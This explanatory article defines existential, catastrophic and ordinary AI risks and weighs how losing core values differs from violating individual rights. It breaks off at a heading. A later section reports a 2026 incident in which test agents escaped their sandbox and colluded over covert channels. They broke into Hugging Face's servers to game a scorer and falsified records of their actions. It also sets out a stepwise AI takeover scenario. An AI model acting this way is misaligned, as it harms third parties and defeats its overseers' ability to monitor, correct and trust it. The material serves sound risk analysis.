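# Existential and Catastrophic AI Risks to Core Human Values, and How They Differ from Risks to Individual Rights

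## Existential risks, core values and individual rights defined

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people in ways that courts and regulators know how to handle, such as when a bank's lending software rejects a creditworthy applicant because of her ethnicity or a driverless car hits a cyclist. Researchers and governments also worry that AI systems that escape human control, or that let a small group hold power permanently, could take away things a whole society depends on, such as self-government, equality before the law and the ability to correct its own mistakes. Existential risks are the most extreme of these threats, the ones from which humanity could not recover. Core human values are part of what people could lose. Individual rights are claims like the rejected applicant's claim against her bank.

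When is a threat to a value existential in scale? How does such a threat differ from a violation of someone's rights? Can human rights law deal with it? Governments also have to decide how to divide their effort between a catastrophe that may never happen and harms that happen every day.

People who work on these questions do not share a vocabulary. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and found the same word used for different problems. For example, "privacy" can mean that a model does not leak personal data from its training material, or that people are free from government surveillance. "Risk", "values" and "rights" also need careful definition.

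### Risk and its three degrees

Sources agree on the basic definition of risk. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the definitions in the EU AI Act (the European Union's general law on AI), defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that drew on over 100 experts, uses almost the same words.

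Neither definition fixes how to combine the two quantities. The simplest rule multiplies them:

expected harm = probability × severity

Suppose a software flaw is certain to harm 1,000 people a year, and another event has a one-in-a-million chance each year of harming a billion. The expected harm is the same, 1,000 people a year. Many people would still treat the two differently, and the definition of risk does not determine whether they should.

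Severity also needs to be broken down, because a single number doesn't show who suffers or for how long. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a literature review from the French Center for AI Safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) reproduce the philosopher Nick Bostrom's grid of scope and severity. Scope ranges from one person to a locality, the whole globe and nearly all future generations. Severity ranges from barely noticeable to endurable to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. Grey and Segerie add a third factor, whether humanity could recover, and use all three to define three degrees of risk.

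| Degree | Scope | Severity | Recovery | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Particular people, a group or a locality | Anything from a lost loan to a death | Someone can correct the fault or compensate for it | Lending software that disadvantages one ethnic group |
| Catastrophic | A large share of humanity, across many countries | Mass death, or the failure of major institutions | Survivors can rebuild | A pandemic from a pathogen that someone designed with AI help |
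| Existential | Humanity as a whole, future generations included | Extinction, or the loss of most of what humanity could become | None | A totalitarian regime that AI makes impossible to remove |

An ordinary risk is a risk of harm that is limited in scope, usually recurs, and can be corrected or compensated. In the lending case, a regulator can order the bank to fix its software, and the bank can pay the applicants it wronged. Such harms are common enough to count. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based international organisation World Internet Conference, cites a monitor run by the OECD, a body of mostly wealthy states. The monitor lists about 2,700 press-reported AI incidents and hazards for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. Software collects these records from the media and sorts them, so part of the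 rise may come from heavier press coverage.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm from which recovery is possible. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population, counting everyone affected and not only those killed. They cite the Black Death and the 1918 influenza as precedents. The figure is a rough guide at best, since one of their own AI examples, malware that cripples a single nation's financial system, would affect a tenth of humanity only if that nation were India or China. Legislators set their own thresholds, often much lower.

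An existential catastrophe permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, either through extinction or through a loss that people survive but cannot reverse. An existential risk is the risk of such an event, whereas a catastrophic risk is one from which humanity could recover. Grey and Segerie count AI surveillance that gives authoritarian rulers control over hundreds of millions of people as catastrophic, on the assumption that societies eventually recover or adapt. They count a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential, although the two might look the same at first. Grey and Segerie point out that humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe afterward, so any useful measure has to come beforehand.

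Some institutions merge the two upper degrees, catastrophic and existential. The World Internet Conference has a single category of "catastrophic and existential risks", which it describes as widespread and difficult to reverse. This blurs the most important distinction on the scale, between harms that people can still work to repair and harms that are irreversible. In the same report, the organization acknowledges that the likelihood of these risks and the conditions that would trigger them remain uncertain. For these risks, there is nothing comparable to the thousands of press records on ordinary harm.

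### Two meanings of "human values"

AI developers and constitutional lawyers both speak of human values, and they usually mean different things.

For a developer, "core values" tends to mean the preferences that training instils in a system. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer uses the ratings as a reward signal to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Bengio and colleagues describe the purpose as bringing the system's behaviour closer to human values and intentions, though in practice those values are the raters' judgments.

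Frontier AI means the most capable AI models of the day, together with the agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) and robots that developers build on them. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges, however, that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's frontier systems have. Most alignment research therefore tries to make systems behave as their developers intend.

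For a lawyer or a political theorist, values are the fundamental commitments of a society. Article 2 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2008) lists six: human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law, and human rights, including those of minorities. It then describes the society that shares these values as one where pluralism, non-discrimination, tolerance, justice, solidarity and equality between women and men prevail. Governments negotiated this list and their states ratified it, and other parts of the world might well write a different one.

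An AI system can be aligned with the wishes of its developer and users and still damage values such as freedom and democracy. For example, a language model that follows those wishes exactly could help a ministry find and suppress opposition journalism.

Writers on AI safety often don't distinguish between the two meanings of "core human values". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) says AI safety is concerned with an AI that has goals "misaligned with core human values" and takes over the world, possibly exterminating humanity. He contrasts this with the concerns of AI ethics, such as bias, deepfakes and loss of privacy. His phrase covers both what the AI fails to pursue and what people would lose as a result. The second meaning matters more for law and government. In this sense, core human values are what people and societies hold fundamental, such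 as dignity, autonomy, equality, self-government and the rule of law.

### What a right is

Calling equality a value means that it matters, but a right to equal treatment also specifies who owes what to whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* describes a right as having a holder, a content (the freedom, protection, status, immunity or benefit due to the holder) and, in most cases, a duty-bearer who must respect, protect or provide that content. Legal systems normally add a remedy for when the duty-bearer fails. In the lending case, the applicant is the holder, the bank is the duty-bearer, equal treatment is the content, and the remedy might be compensation or a fresh decision. Some rights fit this pattern loosely. The encyclopedia notes that certain human rights in law do little more than declare a high-priority goal and make someone responsible for gradual progress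 towards it.

Under human rights treaties, the state is the main duty-bearer. It must not harm people, and it may also have positive obligations, which are duties to protect people from harm by others.

A favourable decision by national authorities does not normally end a person's status as a "victim" before the European Court of Human Rights unless those authorities have acknowledged the breach of the European Convention on Human Rights, at least in substance, and then provided redress for it. In a 2004 Romanian case, the Court held that a presidential pardon did not undo the deterrent effect of a defamation conviction, because the pardon spared the convicted person the sentence but left the conviction standing.

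The EU AI Act treats the breach of a right as a separate kind of harm. Under the Act, an AI malfunction is a "serious incident" if it leads to death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A malfunction that infringes these obligations can therefore qualify even if it causes no death or physical damage.

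### How human rights law tests an interference

Human rights have high priority, but most are not absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of freedom of movement, which a government may temporarily suspend during a riot or a wildfire. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no such exceptions. For the others, courts need a way to tell a justified interference from a violation.

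The Council of Europe, to which the Strasbourg court belongs, presents a three-part test: a limit on free expression must be "prescribed by law", have a legitimate aim and be necessary. Proportionality is part of the third requirement, since the AIRE Centre, a legal charity, explains "necessary in a democratic society" as proportionate to the aim pursued. Lawyers often treat proportionality as a separate fourth step, which makes the reasoning easier to follow.

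Take an invented case. A government bans all AI-generated political video for the month before an election.

1. The state must show a legal basis, meaning a rule that people can find, whose effects they can foresee, and which contains safeguards against abuse. A minister's telephone call to the video platforms would fail at this point.
2. The ban must serve an aim on the Convention's list, which includes national security, public safety, the prevention of crime and the protection of the rights of others. Sparing the government embarrassment is not on it.
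3. The state must show convincingly that it needs the restriction. If a visible label on synthetic video would protect voters equally well, a ban is hard to defend.
4. The burden on speakers must be in proportion to the aim. Judges look at the content of the speech, its likely impact and the severity of the penalty. A ban that caught obvious satire and carried a prison sentence would probably fail here, however sound its purpose.

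The European Court of Human Rights interprets exceptions to free expression strictly. A state that invokes national security must also define that term narrowly and prove a real danger exists, according to a summary of the case law by the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2017).

### Free expression as a value and as a right

Free expression is both a core value and an individual right. In *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights called it one of the "essential foundations" of a democratic society and a basic condition for that society's progress and each person's development. In this sense it is a value, because everyone benefits from living where people can criticise the powerful, including those who never publish anything. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights makes it a right by protecting everyone's freedom to hold opinions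 and to receive and impart information and ideas without interference from public authorities. This protection extends to ideas that offend, shock or disturb.

A Turkish case from 2021 shows how harm to a core value can differ from a violation of individual rights. For nearly two months, a general order stopped the media from reporting on certain aspects of a parliamentary inquiry. A television journalist and two academics with large social-media followings complained to the European Court of Human Rights. The judges accepted the journalist as a victim because the order had directly prevented her from publishing. They rejected the academics' complaints because the order had affected them only indirectly, although public debate had lost the same information in either case.

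Values can also have legal force of their own. In 2021 Hungary passed a law that restricted content portraying homosexuality or gender reassignment, including in broadcasting and advertising. The European Commission sued, and on 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union found that Hungary had infringed Article 2 itself, the first such finding in an action against a member state (*Values of the European Union*, 2026). In the same judgment, the court separately found that the law breached the right to human dignity under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). An analysis for SIEPS, a Swedish institute for European policy studies, concludes that Article 2 can now support a finding of infringement without any other treaty provision. The Commission, an EU institution, did not have to show that the law had injured it.

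## When the loss of a value is an existential catastrophe

Hungary's 2021 law damaged several of the values in Article 2, but a court could rule against it and a later parliament could repeal it. A loss of values becomes existential only when no such remedy is left. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of that point, and which political disasters count as existential depends on the definition used.

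### From extinction to lost expected value

The term "existential risk" goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defines it as a risk where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover, although many individuals and persecuted peoples would not survive it.

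Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. Three of them refer to "posthumanity", roughly a civilisation whose members have far outgrown present human capacities.

| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out in a sudden accident or deliberate attack | A terrorist releases an engineered virus that spreads unnoticed and then kills |
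| Crunch | People live on but never reach posthumanity | A world government uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt and halts progress |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives in a narrow form that leaves out most of what is desirable | A small group controls the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) and imposes its own values |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value | Evolutionary competition wears away core values |

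Only a bang requires extinction. Permanent tyranny appears under two headings, depending on whether the tyrants stop technology or exploit it.

Bostrom revised the definition in 2013 and renamed the classes human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Extinction now had to be premature, a sensible change since the universe will eventually become uninhabitable, and the potential at stake became potential for "desirable" development. The word "desirable" made explicit his 2002 concession that nobody can identify a shriek without first knowing what is desirable.

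The philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition of existential catastrophe to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes a world without humans, a world without civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia, which is "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Lock-in means that changing the values or rulers in place has become impossible or very unlikely. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, requiring that most of humanity's potential be gone but allowing a remote chance of recovery. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recommends saying "the vast majority" of potential, and notes that the destruction can be slow. Gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them, could therefore qualify.

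A remote chance of recovery causes trouble for any definition that requires permanent loss. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. If the regime's arrival doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the term excludes the sort of event that people want to prevent. If it does count and humanity then escapes, the loss wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Like expected harm, expected value is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability and adding up the results. "Value" here means whatever people care about and want in the world.

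In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys the competing definitions and prefers one close to this one, "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She measures the fraction against a baseline in which humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. She accepts that "large" is vague and suggests that either 90% or 50% would be a reasonable threshold.

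### A case in which nobody dies

Suppose humanity has two possible futures. In one, people go on governing themselves and correcting their mistakes, and the future is worth 100. In the other, a small group rules for good. That future is worth 10, because people still have friends, food and some pleasures. Immediate extinction is worth 0. The units are arbitrary and only the proportions matter. On the best evidence, the free future has a 60% chance:

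(0.60 × 100) + (0.40 × 10) = 64

Then a faction takes control of the AI systems that run the world's armies, police forces and communications, without firing a shot. The chance of the free future falls to 5%:

(0.05 × 100) + (0.95 × 10) = 14.5

The future has lost 49.5 of its 64 units of expected value, or about 77%. Nobody has died, and most people may notice nothing unusual that day. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020) allows that some transitions to a dystopia could involve little or no bloodshed or economic damage.

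The takeover is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 50% loss, but not if it is 90%. With these values, no takeover could reach 90%, because even if the bad future became certain, 10 of the 64 units would remain, a loss of 84%. To reach 90%, life under the permanent regime would have to be worth 6.25 units or less. Calling the end of self-government an existential catastrophe therefore implies a claim about how bad life without it would be.

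Definitions that rely on "potential" can give a different answer. If potential means the best future still possible, the takeover has destroyed none of it, because a future worth 100 remains possible. Greaves rejects this reading with the example of a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. Another reading defines potential as the value humanity could expect if it took the best possible course of action. That reading would not count permanent dictatorships as existential catastrophes, yet they are frightening because nobody expects humanity to act so well. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is just expected value.

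If humanity escapes, the value of its future rises from 14.5 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better. They also argue that if the hope of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe. In this example, the value would fall from 14.5 to 10, a loss of 31%, which would not count as an existential catastrophe at a 50% threshold. At that threshold, their claim holds only if the regime is so bad that the hope of escape made up most of the value left.

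### Three premises

The argument that losing a value can be an existential catastrophe runs as follows:

1. The value is a large part of what makes the future good.
2. The loss affects humanity as a whole.
3. The loss is permanent.
4. The loss therefore removes a large fraction of the future's value, which makes it an existential catastrophe.

Few values satisfy the first premise on their own. A world that lost privacy but kept everything else might be worth 80 instead of 100, which is a serious loss but far from the threshold. Convergence Analysis would call this a "non-existential trajectory change", and notes that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant. Self-government is a stronger candidate because other values depend on it. People who cannot remove their rulers will struggle to defend equality or dignity, and they lose their best means of finding and correcting mistakes. This claim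 is partly empirical, and it would be weaker if the permanent rulers were benevolent. But someone who thinks domination spoils a life, however kind the ruler, would still give that future a low value.

The second premise excludes some of the worst things people have done. Bostrom classes genocide as a local risk, one that destroys its victims but not humankind. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that genocide threatens the whole species, because its perpetrators try to change the human condition permanently by eliminating some ways of being human. The objection is partly right, because when a people and its language disappear, the loss is irreversible and everyone loses something. But most of the value of humanity's future may survive, and then the first premise fails even if one accepts the second. Excluding genocide from existential catastrophes implies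 nothing about how wrong it is.

A country can also be trapped while the rest of the world is not. North Korea is arguably a stable local dystopia, according to the entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. As long as free societies exist elsewhere, they may outlast such a regime or help its people.

Greaves uses a deliberately unrealistic case to test whether an existential catastrophe must be permanent. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. If there were enough victims, the loss of expected value could equal that from extinction. Greaves still sees reason not to count the case as an existential catastrophe, because the catastrophes that worry people in practice reduce value across the whole future. On this account, permanence does not follow from the size of the loss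 but is an extra condition that focuses attention on realistic dangers.

### Hard cases

Suppose a worldwide tyranny lasts a century and then falls. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord said that humanity would have about a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species. If value were spread evenly over that time, a century would account for one ten-thousandth of it. In hindsight, the tyranny was not an existential catastrophe unless it left lasting damage. But when it began, people may have had excellent evidence that it would never end. If so, its arrival was an existential catastrophe under the expected-value definition, and its fall was a eucatastrophe. Greaves also considers a definition based on how things actually turn out, which is closer to ordinary speech. Under that definition, people at the time could say only that the takeover was *probably* an existential catastrophe.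 The practical advice is the same under both definitions, because anyone able to prevent a takeover has to act on the evidence available at the time.

A permanent regime could have happy subjects because its rulers had shaped them to like it. Bostrom cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a familiar example. Ord sorts dystopias by how many of the people in them want them. In an enforced dystopia only some do, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an undesired dystopia nobody does, but each person would lose out by being the first to stop sustaining it. Huxley's world is closest to what Ord calls a desired dystopia, in which most people are content. If pleasure is all that matters, such a future might be worth 90 on the scale above. If a good life requires thinking for oneself, it might be worth 10. The subjects' approval can't show whether their lives are good, because the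 rulers would have produced it either way.

People can also give up a value after thinking it over freely. European gentlemen once believed that an insult to their honour justified a duel. Their descendants dropped this belief, and few people regret the change. Value change of this kind is not always a loss. It is harmless when it comes about through a process that people would accept even if they understood exactly how it worked, and when it leaves them free to change their minds again. Value loss means that something of real worth disappears, whether through force, manipulation, competition or error.

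Free reflection makes error less likely but does not rule it out. Ord's examples of desired dystopias include worlds that never recognise some form of injustice and worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion. People could enter either one after an open debate. The danger is greatest when a change of values also removes the chance to reconsider. For the same reason, freezing humanity's values as they are does not protect them. Ord argues that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, simply locking in that state would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes the child no suffering at the time.

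A future in which AI successors replace humanity and lead good lives is harder to judge. Greaves thinks this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors have the intelligence and sentience (the capacity for experience) that give human lives their special importance. People who value the continuation of humanity itself, or its control over its own affairs, will disagree however well the successors live. For many people, the judgment would also depend on whether humans had died out peacefully or been killed.

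The successors might also have no experiences at all. The EA Forum entry describes a scenario of Bostrom's in which people hand over more and more to uploaded minds or AI agents, until a brilliant civilisation contains nobody whose welfare matters. Suppose the successors' future would be worth 100 if they were conscious and 0 if they were not, and the chance that they are conscious is 30%. Replacing humanity then has an expected value of 30, which is 53% less than the original 64. That loss is large enough to be an existential catastrophe at the lower threshold, even though the future might still turn out very well.

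### Disagreement about what is valuable

If existential catastrophe is defined by lost value, people who disagree about what is valuable will also disagree about what counts as one. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp object that such a definition ties the whole field to the values of one group. Bostrom and Ord's examples support this objection, because they include outcomes that plenty of people would be content with. If humanity lived peacefully for a million years but could never become posthuman, Bostrom would class that as a "crunch", a type of existential catastrophe. Ord likewise counts an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress as an existential catastrophe, on the assumption that humanity could have gone much further.

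Moral theories disagree just as sharply. Classical utilitarians want the greatest possible total happiness. According to the EA Forum entry, they might have to call it a dystopia if everyone permanently enjoyed the life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because a world optimised for pleasure could contain vastly more happiness. Greaves mentions views at the other extreme, on which even human extinction would not be very bad, for example because preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness.

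MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Better Futures* essays (2025) examine how much value a civilisation could miss even if it survives. They estimate the value of the future by multiplying the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century by how good the future will be if it does. If that chance is 80% and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of the best it could, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best possible. Removing all risk of near-total loss would raise this to 10%, while perfecting the surviving civilisation would raise it to 80%. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even a free and prosperous society could miss most of the available value through a single moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds.

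Such a shortfall need not be an existential catastrophe in Greaves' sense. If 10% was all that anyone had reason to expect, no event has taken the rest away. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make a related point about planets where life never arose, which are more naturally described as missing a eucatastrophe than as undergoing a catastrophe lasting billions of years. Fairness is another reason to distinguish shortfalls from catastrophes. The more ambitious the ideal used to measure the future, the fewer people share it, and the stronger Cremer and Kemp's objection becomes.

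The objection is weaker for losses that are bad on almost any view. Greaves expects that even people who do not think extinction would be terrible will count some other outcomes, such as a totalitarian takeover, as existential catastrophes. Disagreement is also a reason to fear permanent rule, because if nobody knows which ideal is right, a future in which people can keep arguing and change course is safer than one that a single group has fixed. This reply is not neutral, though, since a believer who is certain that their religion is the only true one has little reason to keep the question open.

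Cremer and Kemp propose separating the ethics of what kinds of society are worth having from the study of how humanity might go extinct or suffer a global catastrophe. This works well for an engineered pandemic, because researchers can estimate deaths without agreeing on an ideal society, but badly for the bloodless takeover, which can be called a disaster only by making a judgement about value. In such cases, naming the value at stake, such as self-government, is better than speaking of "potential", because people who reject the judgement can then see what they are rejecting.

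### Permanence that nobody can observe

A loss can be permanent even if its victims have no proof of it, because nobody living under a regime can observe that it will never end. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made permanent, though only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else may rationally keep hoping, for the rest of human history, that it will end.

The same case creates a puzzle for the expected-value definition. Suppose the subjects think there is a 50% chance that the regime is permanent, and then someone finds a document that proves it is. Their estimate rises to 100%, and the expected value of the future falls sharply. The discovery would then qualify as an existential catastrophe under the definition, which would be odd, since it only reveals one. Greaves solves the puzzle with a technique from decision theory called counterfactual imaging, which considers what would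 follow from the discovery while holding fixed whatever was already true. Finding a document does not make a regime permanent, so the chance of permanence stays at 50% and the discovery destroys no value. By the same test, the takeover does destroy value, because it put the dictators in power.

People can have reason to prevent a catastrophe without being certain that it would happen. Before the first atomic test, some of the people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because people have to act on their best current estimate.

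Those estimates are poor, however. Ord told Fitch that accurately estimating a 1% chance might take at least a thousand trials, and nobody can run even one trial of an existential catastrophe. That leaves reasoning from the best available evidence, which he called a less studied and less certain kind of conjecture. He also warned that institutions convinced they can never fail even once might overreach and diminish humanity's potential in a different way. In the takeover example, the result depends heavily on the 5% chance of escape. If the true figure were 30%, the future would still be worth 37, and the loss would be 42%, too small to count as an existential catastrophe even at the lower threshold.

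## How core values could be lost suddenly

The bloodless takeover described above began with a faction that already controlled the world's armies, police forces and communications. Researchers have described two ways AI could lead to a similar takeover within months or a few years. In the first, misaligned AI systems escape human control. In the second, a few people use obedient AI systems to take power and keep it. Progress on alignment should make the first less likely, but it would not protect against the second and may help the people attempting it.

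### AI systems that escape control

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's affairs against people's wishes. The argument that it would be an existential catastrophe has four premises:

1. Developers build AI systems that can outmanoeuvre the people who oversee them.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals that nobody intended.
3. The systems act on those goals, and people cannot stop them or regain control later.
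4. A future shaped by those goals contains little of what people value.

An AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't hate people, because both help it reach the goal. People may also hand much of their power to AI. In the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, points out that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, even about whom to kill in a war.

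### Why survival might not be enough

The least obvious premise is the fourth, that human values would be lost if AI systems took over, even if people survived. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known argument for it in *Value is Fragile* (2009), which claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it come, in detail, from human morality.

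His reasoning is that good things mostly exist because someone who values them creates them. A powerful AI would create whatever serves its own goals. If those goals included every human value except the dislike of boredom, it might fill the universe with a single perfect experience, repeated forever. A goal system that is 90% right need not produce a future that is 90% as good, just as dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone who is 90% like the person you wanted.

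Value is fragile if losing one good ruins the others and if the AI optimises to the extreme. For example, suppose people need both pleasure and variety, and the worth of a future is the amount of one multiplied by the amount of the other. An AI has 100 units of resources to divide between them. The best split is 50 and 50, which gives 2,500. An AI that slightly favours pleasure and doesn't optimise very hard might choose 60 and 40, which still gives 2,400. But an AI whose goal leaves out variety, and which pursues that goal to the limit, chooses 100 and 0, and the future is worth nothing. If the two goods were added instead of multiplied, every split would be worth 100 and leaving out variety would do no harm.

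One objection is that the claim is parochial, because alien minds might find great value in goals that mean nothing to humans. Yudkowsky replies that he would welcome a civilisation of such minds, but that most possible goals would not produce minds with rich and interesting lives.

*On the fragility of values*, a forum post, argues that human values survive being mixed with foreign ones if someone has specified them fully, and that the danger lies in getting the specification wrong. For example, an AI that wants both human flourishing and some pointless quantity, such as the number of paperclips, will provide plenty of both if flourishing takes up only a small part of what the AI can do. A reader's reply to the post adds that things can be plentiful without anyone maximising them, as the modern economy produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without anyone aiming to. This is true, but carbon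 dioxide is a by-product of burning fuel, and friendship and self-government are less likely to be by-products of whatever an AI is building.

The fragility argument may also be too broad, since it gives as much reason to worry about human rulers as about AI. Two people's ideals differ as well, and if each ideal were pursued to the extreme, each person might find the other's perfect world worthless. Respect for autonomy could address both worries. An AI that reliably left people room to live by their own values would not need to have those values exactly right, though developers would still have to instil respect for autonomy securely.

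Since 2009, developers have built language models that learn from human writing and can describe human values in considerable detail, so an AI whose training included nothing about boredom is hard to imagine. Being able to describe values doesn't guarantee that a system will act on them, and an incident in 2026 gave some evidence about whether systems do.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

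OpenAI had given the agents a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting a security flaw in a program. The agents were meant to work alone, without internet access. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

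Many agents with such tasks found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, reached the internet and began pooling their work. METR counted about 1,200 agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

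The agents had a narrow motive for attacking Hugging Face, which was mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR found that within hours they had a way to work out the right answers without solving the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's account of the motive puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions. OpenAI also says that its scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

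The incident strongly supports the second premise, that AI systems can pursue goals nobody intended, because nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack another company. OpenAI found that training had reinforced a growing tendency to cheat in complex ways, which may have contributed to the attack. It also found that agents adopted one another's goals. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

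The agents' reasoning also shows that a system can recognise a human value it learned in training without acting on it. According to METR, agents identified the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet joined because it might help the group. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, over 90% took part. Some refused, including one that described the others' conduct as "clearly unethical".

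The evidence is mixed on the first premise, that AI systems can outmanoeuvre their overseers. Working together, the agents reached milestones that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time. Some agents risked failing their own task so that the group could learn something. But they also got in each other's way, and they never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

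The agents did try to hide what they had done. At least 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained falsified records of an agent's actions, although the cases it found were small and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, writes in a shorter summary with the same title that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer, but the same techniques could mislead a human investigator.

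The third premise requires that people cannot regain control, and here they did. OpenAI's account describes no resistance when staff began stopping the test runs. The company had left out protections it gives its customers. In later tests, its normal ChatGPT instructions and controls cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These are the company's own findings, and METR's investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked.

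OpenAI's staff reacted more slowly than its software might have. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and gain forbidden internet access, but staff handling a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals. By September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments with current systems.

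METR did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the report. The researchers could not run the main model themselves, and they relied on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry would need access to the models, the staff and the training data.

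Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion. In Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is describing how far the behaviour has moved in scale, cooperation and ambition, and is not giving a probability. Several steps in her scenario have yet to happen:

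1. Agents set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Cotra expects frontier agents to be capable of this within about six months of August 2026.
2. They weaken the systems that should detect them and bring newer, more capable models into the group.
3. The company hands over more and more of its work to these models, until the group controls how it develops AI.
4. Governments and armies come to depend on the same systems, which can then seize power by force.

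The last two steps depend on decisions people have not yet made. A company could refuse to hand over work that nobody can check, and an army could keep AI out of its command systems. The first two steps are closer to what the agents did in July, though none of the published evidence shows them planning a lasting presence for its own sake. One reader of Cotra's essay asks whether "rogue" is the right word for systems that were trying very hard to complete a task. It may not be, but the victim of such an attack would suffer the same harm.

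In a report published before the July incident, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not cause a loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists five things AI would have to do much better: plan over long periods, hide its actions, evade oversight, gain access to real systems and resist shutdown. The agents made visible progress on the first four, but the incident provides no evidence about the fifth.

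### Obedient AI in the hands of a few

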